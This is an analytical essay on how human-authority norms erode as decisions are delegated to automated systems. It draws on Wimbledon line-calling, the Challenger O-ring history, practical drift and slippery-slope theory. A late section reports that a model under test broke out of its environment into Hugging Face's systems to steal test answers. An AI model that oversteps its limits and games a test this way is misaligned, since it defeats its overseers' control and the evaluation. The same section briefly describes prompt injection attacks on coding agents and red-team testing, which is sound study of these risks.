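# How Delegating Decisions to Automated Systems Becomes Normal

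## Delegation, human authority and the question of gradual change

Automated systems now make many decisions that people used to make, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which posts stay on a social network and how an airliner holds its course. People often object when someone first proposes such a change and treat it as routine some years later. Sometimes the rule that a human decides officially remains in place throughout. One explanation is habituation through small steps. Each extension of the machine's role looks minor beside the one before, so nobody has to repeal the rule or openly break it. Other explanations are less troubling, and some of them are probably right in some cases. Systems improve and people notice, or an organisation has too many decisions for people to review them all.

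Line calls in tennis are a convenient example because the steps have dates. At Wimbledon, line judges used to decide whether a ball had landed in or out. From 2007, players could challenge a call and ask for a video replay. In 2025, the All England Club, which runs the tournament, replaced the judges with cameras that make every call (Fendrich, 2025, *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). The club kept 80 of the 300 line judges to assist the chair umpires and to step in if the cameras fail, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2025).

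On 6 July 2025, someone switched off Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system by mistake during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, and three points were played before anyone noticed. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, ruled on two of them himself. On the other, Kartal hit the ball long, no call came, and Helwerth ordered the players to replay the point. The Associated Press noted in *Wimbledon's shift from line judges to electronic system not seamless* that the tournament had scrapped its replay review along with the line judges. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said that Helwerth could have made the call and presumably felt he had not seen the ball properly. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he thought the ball was out.

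Delegation means letting an automated system decide all or part of a matter that a person used to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a handover counts as delegation only if it also assigns authority and responsibility, with accountability for the outcome. The broader definition fits the historical record better, because organisations often hand over decisions but leave the responsibility with people. After the Centre Court failure, for example, the club blamed "human error".

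A human-authority norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that a person must make or approve a given kind of decision. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors standard, that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk.

### Formal and effective authority

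Helwerth had the formal authority, the kind that a rule or job title gives, to call the ball out. Effective authority is the ability and habit of examining a decision and changing it, and he did not exercise it on the disputed point. One match cannot show that umpires have lost the habit, since he did call the two other points and an umpire can miss a ball in any era.

The distinction comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from what they called real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at the outset. By spending effort, the subordinate learns what the projects are worth with probability e, and the boss learns it with probability E. A boss who has learned the values picks her own favourite. A boss who has learned nothing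 accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is her gain from the best project, α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term is the value of rubber-stamping, and it is positive. The equation also gives the value of looking harder: each extra unit of E brings her B·(1 − e·α), before costs. If e·α is 0.5, looking is worth half of B. If e·α rises to 0.95, looking is worth a twentieth of B, and a sensible boss does much less of it.

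An automated system has no career to advance, but the model applies as long as the system's output sometimes differs from what an informed reviewer would choose. A reviewer may therefore stop examining cases for good reasons, though she may also stop for bad ones. Aghion and Tirole add that an overloaded boss loses effective control and endorses many poor projects against her will, and that urgency has the same effect. The basic model does not include habit, so it helps show how much authority a person can lose without it.

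*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines an overseer as effective only if they have all of causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Helwerth had causal power but, Bolton guessed, lacked epistemic access. Overseers can also understand the situation but lack causal power. In 2020 the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, cites this case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a warning against symbolic oversight.

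Nominal oversight here means human approval that continues after real examination has stopped. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, in northern England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the tool. This suggests nominal oversight but does not prove it, because officers would also follow a tool that was usually right.

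### The stages of delegation

Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The FAA standard reproduces a later list of ten levels. Five stages are enough to track a norm over time, and each of the ten levels fits into one of them.

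| Stage | What the person does | Levels in the FAA list |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | Makes the decision unaided | The system gives no help |
| Is advised | Chooses after seeing the system's options | The system lists all options, shortlists a few, or recommends one |
| Approves each case | Says yes or no before anything happens | The system acts only on approval |
| Monitors and can intervene | Watches, and stops what looks wrong | The system leaves a short time for a veto |
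| Learns of the result afterwards | Reads a report, if there is one | The system acts, then reports always, on request, or when its own rules call for it; or acts with no human part at all |

Real cases fit the table only roughly. In Wimbledon's challenge years, a person made the call first and the camera system could overturn it if a player challenged, an arrangement the table doesn't include. Since 2025, the camera system has made the line calls and the umpire has monitored it.

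Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a similar scale for AI agents, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. They name each level for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Their approver does less than the person who approves each case in the table, since the agent asks only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. Their observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so developers can build a very capable agent that still consults its user before every action. If that is right, a decision moves down the table only when somebody moves it, even if the technology improves, and one can ask who moved it, when and why.

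The table describes formal arrangements, which may differ from practice. A clerk who approves every case without reading it is in practice an example of the last row, despite formally belonging to the third. Feng and colleagues list how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem of the approver role.

### How a norm can end

Human authority over a decision ends most plainly when someone with the right to change the rule repeals it in public, on a known date, so that opponents know what to oppose. Wimbledon removed its line judges this way.

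In an open breach, the rule stays in place and people defy it until nobody enforces it. Political scientists have studied this mostly among states. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six case studies to examine when challengers abolish an international norm and when they only narrow it. They found that challengers contest a norm by not complying with it when the norm is not part of an international negotiation system. A breach is visible, and defenders of the norm can point to an offender.

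A norm can also lose its effect while remaining formally in force. The rule still requires a human decision, and a human signs each approval in compliance with it, but the signature no longer changes anything. The central claim at issue is that this happens, and does so through small steps. A similar process in public policy is policy drift, which Galvin and Hacker, in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define as a change in a policy's outcomes caused by a failure to update its rules as circumstances change. For example, a minimum wage loses value if no legislature raises it while prices climb. In the same way, a rule that an officer must sign every decision has a different effect at a thousand decisions a day than at ten. Drift requires only a change in circumstances, whereas the habituation claim also involves a change in people. So does the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the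 normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because no harm has followed.

*Why norms rarely die* disputes scholars' claims that the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare are dead or dying. It argues that these norms persist even though compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift and actors carve out exceptions. Those are norms between states, and an office procedure may be more fragile, but the same caution applies. A year in which reviewers changed almost nothing does not prove that the human-authority norm has gone. Proving that would take evidence that people no longer regard a missing review as a failing, or that real review did not return after a bad error.

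### Rival explanations, and what would count as evidence

When reviewers change fewer of an automated system's outputs than they used to, the system may have improved and the reviewers may have noticed. In that case their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual reliability, and the change is an improvement. Bolton gave this kind of reason for using the cameras. According to RNZ, she told reporters that the purpose was accurate calls and said, "It's not a money-saving exercise." Her statement does not settle the matter, because she speaks for the club that made the decision, and the club now needs far fewer judges.

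Cost or competition may have forced the change instead. A reviewer with a thousand cases and one afternoon will approve most of them with little scrutiny, whatever she believes about the machine. If this explanation is right, she would review cases more carefully when given more time, which can be tested where the records allow it.

Reviewers may also have become habituated, with repetition wearing down their attention whatever the evidence about reliability. This is hard to tell apart from justified trust because the same history can produce both. The FAA standard notes that people place more trust in automation they believe to be highly reliable, and that constant high reliability may also make them complacent and less vigilant. If the system gets worse, a reviewer who has learned from experience should start checking more closely, while a habituated one will not. All three causes can also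 work together. For example, a firm may cut its reviewers because the system improved, and the remaining few may then grow careless.

Evidence must meet four requirements to separate these explanations, and few sources meet them all. It must establish the starting norm, so that any decline can be measured. It must date each step, to show whether attention fell before or after the system improved, the staff shrank or the rule changed. It must measure effective authority by what reviewers did. It must also provide some way to rule out justified trust.

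The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, is a poor measure of oversight on its own because it also depends on how often the system matches the reviewer's judgment. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, boss and subordinate prefer the same project with probability α. A reviewer who has examined a proposal therefore overrules it with probability 1 − α, and if she examines a share E of all proposals, the override rate is E·(1 − α). A conscientious reviewer who examines 90 per cent of cases, with a system that matches her judgment 98 per cent of the time, overrides 1.8 per cent of all cases. A negligent reviewer who examines only 9 per cent has the same override rate if the system matches her judgment 80 per cent of the time. The override rate becomes informative when the system's quality can be established separately, through errors that an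 experimenter planted, a later audit, or a period in which the system is known to have got worse.

The tennis example is weak evidence by these standards. The starting norm is clear and the steps have dates, but the only measure of the umpires' effective authority comes from three points in one match, and the cameras may be better than the judges were.

### Why the question matters for gradual disempowerment

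*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any seizure of power, whereas accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve a sudden loss of control. In its account, these institutions serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them by voting and buying, but more because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Machines that do the same work better or more cheaply remove that need. Firms and governments that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't, and when people lose influence in one domain, their influence in the others becomes harder to defend. People could still vote and "nominally" hold sovereignty while AI systems drafted and applied the law. The paper also expects companies to have strong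 incentives to delegate decisions to AI regardless of the letter or spirit of the law. Norms of human authority would then survive formally but have no effect across a whole society. The case for this rests largely on incentives and on analogies, such as states that can ignore taxpayers because they have oil revenue. Earlier cases of delegation can test one part of this argument by showing whether a rule that a human must decide keeps its force once a machine can make the decision.

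Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mainly on competition and does not depend on habituation. It would also stand if people's trust in each system turned out to be justified, because they hold that society can drift away from human interests even while every individual system does what its operators ask. Habituation would matter mainly as an answer to the objection that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026) presses that objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that gradual scenarios of this kind portray society as sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop reinforcing the danger and none checking it, which is not how people have behaved towards earlier technologies. This is somewhat overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. But the objection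 can be tested against the historical record. If Jedlička is right, there should be decisions that people went on contesting for decades, and places that declined automated systems when their neighbours adopted them, such as the French Open, which still had line judges in 2025.

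## What research on normalization of deviance found

Research on the normalization of deviance studies people who could have stopped a dangerous practice, met regularly to consider stopping it, and carried on each time, whereas Jedlička expects people to resist changes that endanger them. Its founding case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. After ten years of research, Vaughan (1996) concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the engineers and managers had followed their organisation's rules as they understood them. That conclusion makes the case relevant to delegation, although no machine took over a human decision at NASA, the US space agency.

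### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. The design standard did not allow hot gas from the burning fuel to damage either ring. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, trouble with the joint began early in the programme. Tests suggested a serious flaw, but the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not accept this, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable.

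After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers took apart the recovered boosters and found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of about 0.05 inches. They traced the damage to holes in the putty that shielded the rings, changed the putty, and found no erosion after the next flight.

Erosion returned in early 1984, and this time Thiokol and NASA worked out how much they could accept. They calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.09 inches of rubber, because the jet would die away as pressure built up in front of the ring. In laboratory tests, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. They also counted on the backup ring if the first one failed. NASA accepted the argument, and erosion within the calculated limit became an acceptable risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, later attacked a similar claim, that the rings had a safety factor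 of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. Feynman argued that a bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry undamaged.

The damage got worse in 1985. After a cold launch in January, with the joints at about 53°F, engineers found soot beyond a primary ring, a sign that gas had got past it. After an April launch, they found one primary ring burned through and its backup starting to erode, so they could no longer rely on the backup to stay intact. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed, through an official procedure that was signed and documented, while Thiokol worked on the joint.

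Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated through these years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then served as evidence at the next review.

The space shuttle's flight record before the Challenger disaster was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights. If every flight carries the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns is (1 − p)^24, which falls below 5 per cent only when p is above about 12 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the flight record alone could not rule out a loss rate of one flight in nine.

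### The teleconference before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the January 1985 flight, because cold rubber is stiffer and closes gaps more slowly. Marshall's managers attacked the link with cold because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. It was 36°F at lift-off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

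The Rogers Commission found that the people with the final say at NASA did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. It judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

In Vaughan's view, the earlier reviews had largely settled the argument before it started. NASA had officially accepted O-ring erosion, and its engineers expected anyone who wanted to reopen the question to bring quantitative evidence. The Thiokol engineers had a well-founded worry but only a few data points, which seemed to conflict.

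### Why people who followed the rules accepted the risk

Vaughan was looking for a case of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine that from the Rogers Commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the ..." Then she read the records in the National Archives and decided that the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's people used to talk about risk. She found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making structure.

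She gives three causes. The first is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers who dealt with the boosters every day. Each decision to accept erosion became the starting point for the next, until the group saw as normal what an outsider would have found alarming. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports her view that behaviour can be deviant to outsiders but acceptable inside an organisation.

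Production pressure came from the launch schedule and limited budgets. In Vaughan's account, this pressure had become part of the job, and trading safety against cost and schedule was "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". Her account differs from the misconduct explanation, in which managers under pressure knowingly break a safety rule.

She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers and specialisms keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Engineers condensed their findings at each level of review, and senior officials who received the summaries saw a problem that someone had already analysed and accepted. This would explain why the officials in charge of the launch knew so little about the rings.

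The commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. It found that NASA had minimised the joint problems in briefings and reports as those problems grew. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's view this way: managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account is more persuasive about what people believed, because it draws on documents from before the accident and because she had expected to find the opposite. But papers written for a review show what their writers were ready to defend, and a manager with private doubts could have written much the same papers.

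In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) described the histories of both accidents under the heading of normalization of deviance. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote that chapter herself, so it is not independent confirmation of her theory. Columbia is still evidence that the pattern can return after a disaster, a public inquiry and a well-known book about it.

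Vaughan's study supports one part of the claim about human-authority norms, that a standard can lose its force while everyone follows the procedures meant to protect it. It gives less support to habituation, because NASA's engineers kept examining the rings. They took the boosters apart after each flight, measured the damage and argued about it, but they came to accept more of it. A reviewer who approves a machine's output without reading it has a different problem, which two related theories describe better.

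### Practical drift and the boundary of safe operation

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, studied the shooting down of two American Black Hawk helicopters by two American fighters over northern Iraq in April 1994. All 26 people in the helicopters died. Snook used the term practical drift for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for a situation in which every unit depends on the others. Most days are quieter than that, the rules seem excessive, and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adaptations do no harm while the units have little to do with one another. When the units suddenly do depend on one another, each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

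In Iraq, the written procedure required aircraft to change an electronic identification code when they entered the no-fly zone, but the Army's helicopter crews had long kept the same code for the whole flight. The fighter pilots checked for the prescribed code and did not get it. Among several other failures that day, the pilots misidentified the helicopters by sight, and controllers in a surveillance aircraft who could have warned them stayed silent.

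NASA changed its official standard, with signatures at each step, whereas in Snook's case people stopped following a written procedure that had not changed. Snook's case is closer to a human review rule that remains in writing but is no longer followed. A danger similar to the one Snook describes also exists in delegation. A reviewer may check lightly because she assumes the developers tested the system thoroughly, while the developers release it with known weaknesses because they assume a reviewer will catch the errors.

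Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People at work have some freedom in how they do a task, within three limits. The organisation can't lose too much money, the staff can't have too much work, and the operation has to stay safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and staff find easier ways to do things to stay away from the second. Both pressures act every day and push practice towards the limit of safety. Rasmussen expected practice to migrate in that direction through many small variations, each reasonable where it occurs, unless something counters these pressures.

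Rasmussen added that layers of protection can make this worse. If a plant has several independent safeguards, a lapse in one has no visible effect because the others still hold. Staff therefore get no warning that they have lost part of their safety margin, and the safeguards can decay one after another. A person who reviews the output of a usually accurate automated system is this kind of safeguard, because on most days nothing happens if she stops reading it.

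In Rasmussen's model, pressure to reduce costs and effort is enough to move work toward the safety limit, even without loss of attention, false beliefs or bad intentions. The model is broad but hard to test, because almost any change that saves time or money can count as migration, and where the safety limit lies is often unknown until someone crosses it. Rasmussen preferred to address the problem by making the limit visible to the people working near it. For human review, this could mean planting known errors among the cases and telling reviewers how many they missed.

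### Does the theory transfer to delegation?

Challenger was a clear case largely because NASA had a technical standard and could measure departures from it in thousandths of an inch. When an organisation hands decisions to a machine, a rule that "a human must review each decision" seldom specifies how long the review should take or what the reviewer must look at. If the reviewer's attention falls by half, she has not clearly broken the rule, and nobody has to justify the change in writing. The sequence that Vaughan found may never start, because it begins when somebody notices a departure from the standard. A vague norm may therefore weaken more easily than an exact one, and the change is harder to prove.

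Delegation is also often permitted. The All England Club had the right to replace its line judges and did so publicly. Calling this deviance would assume that the old arrangement was correct. The concept applies only where a standard still requires human judgment and practice has departed from it.

An automated system may make better decisions than the person it replaces, whereas erosion never made a booster joint work better. Anyone who applies Vaughan's theory to automated decisions therefore needs separate evidence that departing from the earlier norm did harm or added risk, because the theory cannot establish that.

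Delegation to automated systems also has no known equivalent of the Challenger disaster, which was shown on live television and led to an inquiry that collected the documents Vaughan later read. Bad automated decisions tend to be small and scattered. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan rarely learns why, and may never meet another applicant with the same problem. This kind of drift could go on for decades without an inquiry, so the lack of known disasters is little evidence of how common it is.

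The concept of structural secrecy applies more easily to automated decisions. A senior manager at a firm that requires human review will usually see the share of decisions that reviewers signed, which can stay at 100 per cent while the reviewers read less and less. Production pressure applies too, since organizations usually buy automated systems to process more cases at lower cost.

### Rehberger, Willison and the coding agents

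In the essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's concept to language models that can take actions, such as sending messages or running code. He focuses on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Rehberger argues that a model will not reliably follow its user's instructions, especially under attack, yet companies increasingly let its output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he writes, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

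This is the same inference that was drawn from 24 safe flights, but it is weaker here. Nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail, whereas an attacker looks for the conditions in which a system will fail and may wait until an attack is worth the trouble. Rehberger can also cite an actual standard, the old computer security rule that a program should not trust input from unknown sources. The case is weaker on the companies' motives. Vaughan could check what NASA's people believed against an archive of their internal papers, but outsiders have nothing comparable for AI companies. Some of these companies may understand the risk and accept it for commercial reasons, which would be either the knowing misconduct that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for NASA or an ordinary business gamble.

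The concept has also changed as others have used it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, explains deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". The Challenger case fits only the second part of that description, since Vaughan's main finding was that NASA had followed its protocols.

In January 2026, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" within a year for the security of coding agents, which are programs that write software and run commands on the user's own computer. The predicted disaster was a prompt injection attack that made headlines, at worst a worm that spread from one programmer's published code to the next programmer's machine. Willison described normalization from personal experience. Many people, Willison included, gave these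 agents almost unlimited access, and "every time I do it, my computer doesn't get wiped". Willison also admitted to having made much the same prediction every six months, and it had not yet come true.

The prediction had still not come true by late September 2026. Willison (2026) reported in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that there had been plenty of noise about agent security, but that the specific disaster, in which hijacked coding agents cause real economic damage, "hasn't really played out". A serious accident of another kind had happened in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails turned off. The model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that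 happened*, no outsider had hijacked the agent. The incident therefore does not fulfil the prediction, but it does show that agents could do serious damage in a way the prediction had left out.

The theory predicts a long quiet period before an accident, so one failed forecast is weak evidence against it. But if quiet months count as incubation and a disaster counts as confirmation, no accident record could count against the theory. Testing it requires some other measure of the danger.

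Anthropic published measurements of this sort in August 2026, when it was about to make "auto mode" the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, software screens the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic cited a test in which 13.6 per cent of human testers refused a planted dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of such commands. It had also commissioned an outside firm to try 720 prompt injection attacks on three of its models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack using a malicious software package that auto mode might not stop.

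By the calculation used above for the shuttle, 720 failures in a row would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4 per cent if the attempts were independent. The attempts were not fully independent, because they came from 72 scenarios, and real attackers can invent others. The tests are still much better grounds for relaxing human approval than the fact that the system worked last time. Case-by-case approval had become largely nominal, at least in the test. The company then publicly replaced it as the default on a stated date and gave its weakness as a reason, so the norm did not fade unnoticed.

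### Counting the drifts that ended well

Researchers usually apply the theory after an accident, when they already know the outcome. They look back for departures from the rules and nearly always find some. But hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were at the time, and a sample made up of accidents leaves out every organisation that departed from its rules in the same way without having an accident.

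Studying only accidents can make drift from written procedures look dangerous even when it makes no difference. Suppose that 90 of 100 organisations drift, and that 10 of the 100 have a serious accident, 9 of them among those that drifted. The accident rate is 10% both for organisations that drifted (9 of 90) and for those that did not (1 of 10), but anyone who studies only the ten accidents will find drift in nine of them.

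When NASA and Thiokol managers considered whether temperature affected the O-rings, they mistakenly compared only the flights on which rings had been damaged. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission published a plot of them with a second plot that included the undamaged flights, and the second showed that damage was more common at low temperatures. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

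Vaughan guarded well against hindsight by reconstructing each decision from what people knew and wrote at the time. She found that the warnings had reached them mixed with reassuring results, or so often that they seemed routine. Her study also depends less on the accident than the objection implies. NASA came to accept erosion in its reviews between 1981 and 1985, and that would be true even if Challenger had landed safely. The selection problem mainly affects the further claim that this kind of drift makes accidents more likely. The question about human-authority norms depends more on how groups come to accept a departure than on how often it ends in disaster.

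Selection bias is still a problem, because studying accidents means studying the groups that failed to correct themselves. When engineers find an anomaly, ground the fleet and restore the old standard, there is no disaster to study, and nobody knows how many such cases there are for each one like Challenger. The remedy is to observe ordinary work, as some airlines do with line operations safety audits. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record the errors crews make and how they deal with them. Researchers studying delegation could similarly choose cases by the kind of decision an organisation handed over, before knowing how it turned out, and include organisations that tried automation and went back to human review.

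## How a rule can lose its effect in small steps: mechanisms and a worked example

NASA's engineers recorded and debated each new kind of O-ring damage. A rule that a person must review every automated decision can weaken with much less debate, because the changes that weaken it are mostly ordinary ones to staffing, software settings and budgets. Several mechanisms could weaken the rule this way, and only some of them depend on people failing to pay attention, which matters for anyone who wants to stop them.

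### A baseline that moves with practice

People may judge the size of a change by comparing it with last year's practice instead of the written rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the path to software that writes, defends and tests itself as a series of steps that each look like a modest extension of the one before.

Suppose a company's rule requires staff to review every decision its system makes. Each year the share of decisions they review falls by 5 percentage points, and people object only to a change of more than 10 points in one year.

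| Year | Share reviewed | Change from last year | Change from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 90% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 85% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 50% | 5 points | 50 points |
| 20 | 0% | 5 points | 100 points |

When each step is compared only with the previous year's practice, none is large enough to notice, and after twenty years the company no longer reviews any decisions. Comparing each step with the original rule leads to an objection at the third step, when the company still reviews 85 per cent of decisions.

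People can notice the change without remembering the original rule, because comparing this year with three years ago shows a fall of 15 points. With smaller steps of one point a year, they would have to remember back eleven years, which is longer than many people stay in a job.

The result also depends on how people measure change. If they object to losing more than a tenth of the remaining review in a single step, they will object only at the twelfth step, when the share falls from 45 to 40 per cent. In practice, the company may not publish the share, and then people cannot measure the change.

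People can also fail to notice when the system itself gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only 12.5 per cent of the 48 physicians reported noticing that the AI they were using had become less reliable.

### When one step makes the next more likely

Small steps can follow one another without forming a slippery slope. If the system improves every year, each year's improvement may lead to a cut in review that would have happened without the earlier cuts. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Volokh (2003) separates the two cases by defining a slope as a situation where decision A materially raises the probability that other people will later make decision B, which some of A's supporters oppose. Volokh thinks slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters who have unlimited time and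 who like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If B is unpopular with such voters today, it will still be unpopular after A.

A slippery slope can arise when one decision makes the next one cheaper. Volokh's example is a town that considers putting cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20 per cent want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent would accept cameras with both features. But 30 per cent of the voters in each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. A vote on the full system fails, with 42 per cent in favour. A vote on plain cameras passes with 56 per cent. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and 60 per cent vote to add face recognition, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

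An insurer that buys a system to advise its claims staff is in a similar position. It spends money connecting the system to its records and fixing early errors, after which letting the system decide claims by itself costs little more. Staff who wanted only advice will have helped bring about automated decisions they opposed, without habituation playing any part.

Other slippery slopes work by changing people's attitudes. People who lack the time to study a question may take the existence of a law as evidence that the law is right. Volokh expects this mainly where people have no strong views, trust the institution and think the question needs an expert. He calls these conjectures unproven, but all three conditions seem common when an organisation automates a technical decision.

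People also tend to prefer the middle option. In an experiment Volokh cites, buyers split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, buyers chose the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, people used to deciding alone may see a system that decides subject to a human veto as extreme, while people used to machine recommendations may see it as a compromise between advice and full automation.

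Volokh also thinks it makes sense for people to spend little time on small changes and to defer to institutions they usually trust, such as the media or reputable interest groups. That deference helps a small change only if those institutions support it. The company in the table shows how tolerance of small changes can create a slope. A proposal to go straight from 100 to 85 per cent would meet objections. After the first cut to 95 per cent, going to 85 is a change of only 10 points, and the proposal passes.

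Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges and did not focus on administrative decisions. In a company, a manager can often decide without needing a majority, so the voting arithmetic matters less and the cost argument probably matters more. He also allows that A can make B less likely, as an advisory system might if it embarrassed its owner.

### Defaults, workload and competitors

If a system that used to ask before acting now acts without asking, people have to choose to review its actions rather than choose to skip the review. They may value review as much as before, but it now takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

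Asking for approval too often can lead an organisation to stop asking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The requests then achieve little, which is a fair reason to turn them off, and doing so may well be an improvement, as it seems to have been with Claude Code's auto mode. But the organisation also loses a source of evidence, because it can no longer count how often people refuse.

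A growing workload can weaken a rule even if nobody changes it, as in policy drift. A reviewer with 400 working minutes in a day can give 40 minutes to each of ten decisions, but only 24 seconds to each of a thousand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it. The organisation could hire more reviewers, so saturation is partly a choice. Meeting records may never describe it as a choice about oversight, because the recorded decision was to handle more cases with the same staff.

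Competitors who have already delegated make it harder to hold out. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users before running an experiment with programmers. One of the 12, a graduate student, said that people who did not use AI tools would fall behind because others were using them. Each firm that delegates adds to the pressure on the rest, so this can be a slope in Volokh's sense even if no firm moves gradually. A firm might drop human review in a single step, knowing exactly what it was giving up.

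### Bainbridge on the loss of practice

All these mechanisms could leave the reviewer as capable as before, but Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation also takes away that capability. The paper was mainly about industrial plants where the designers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch the system and take over if it failed.

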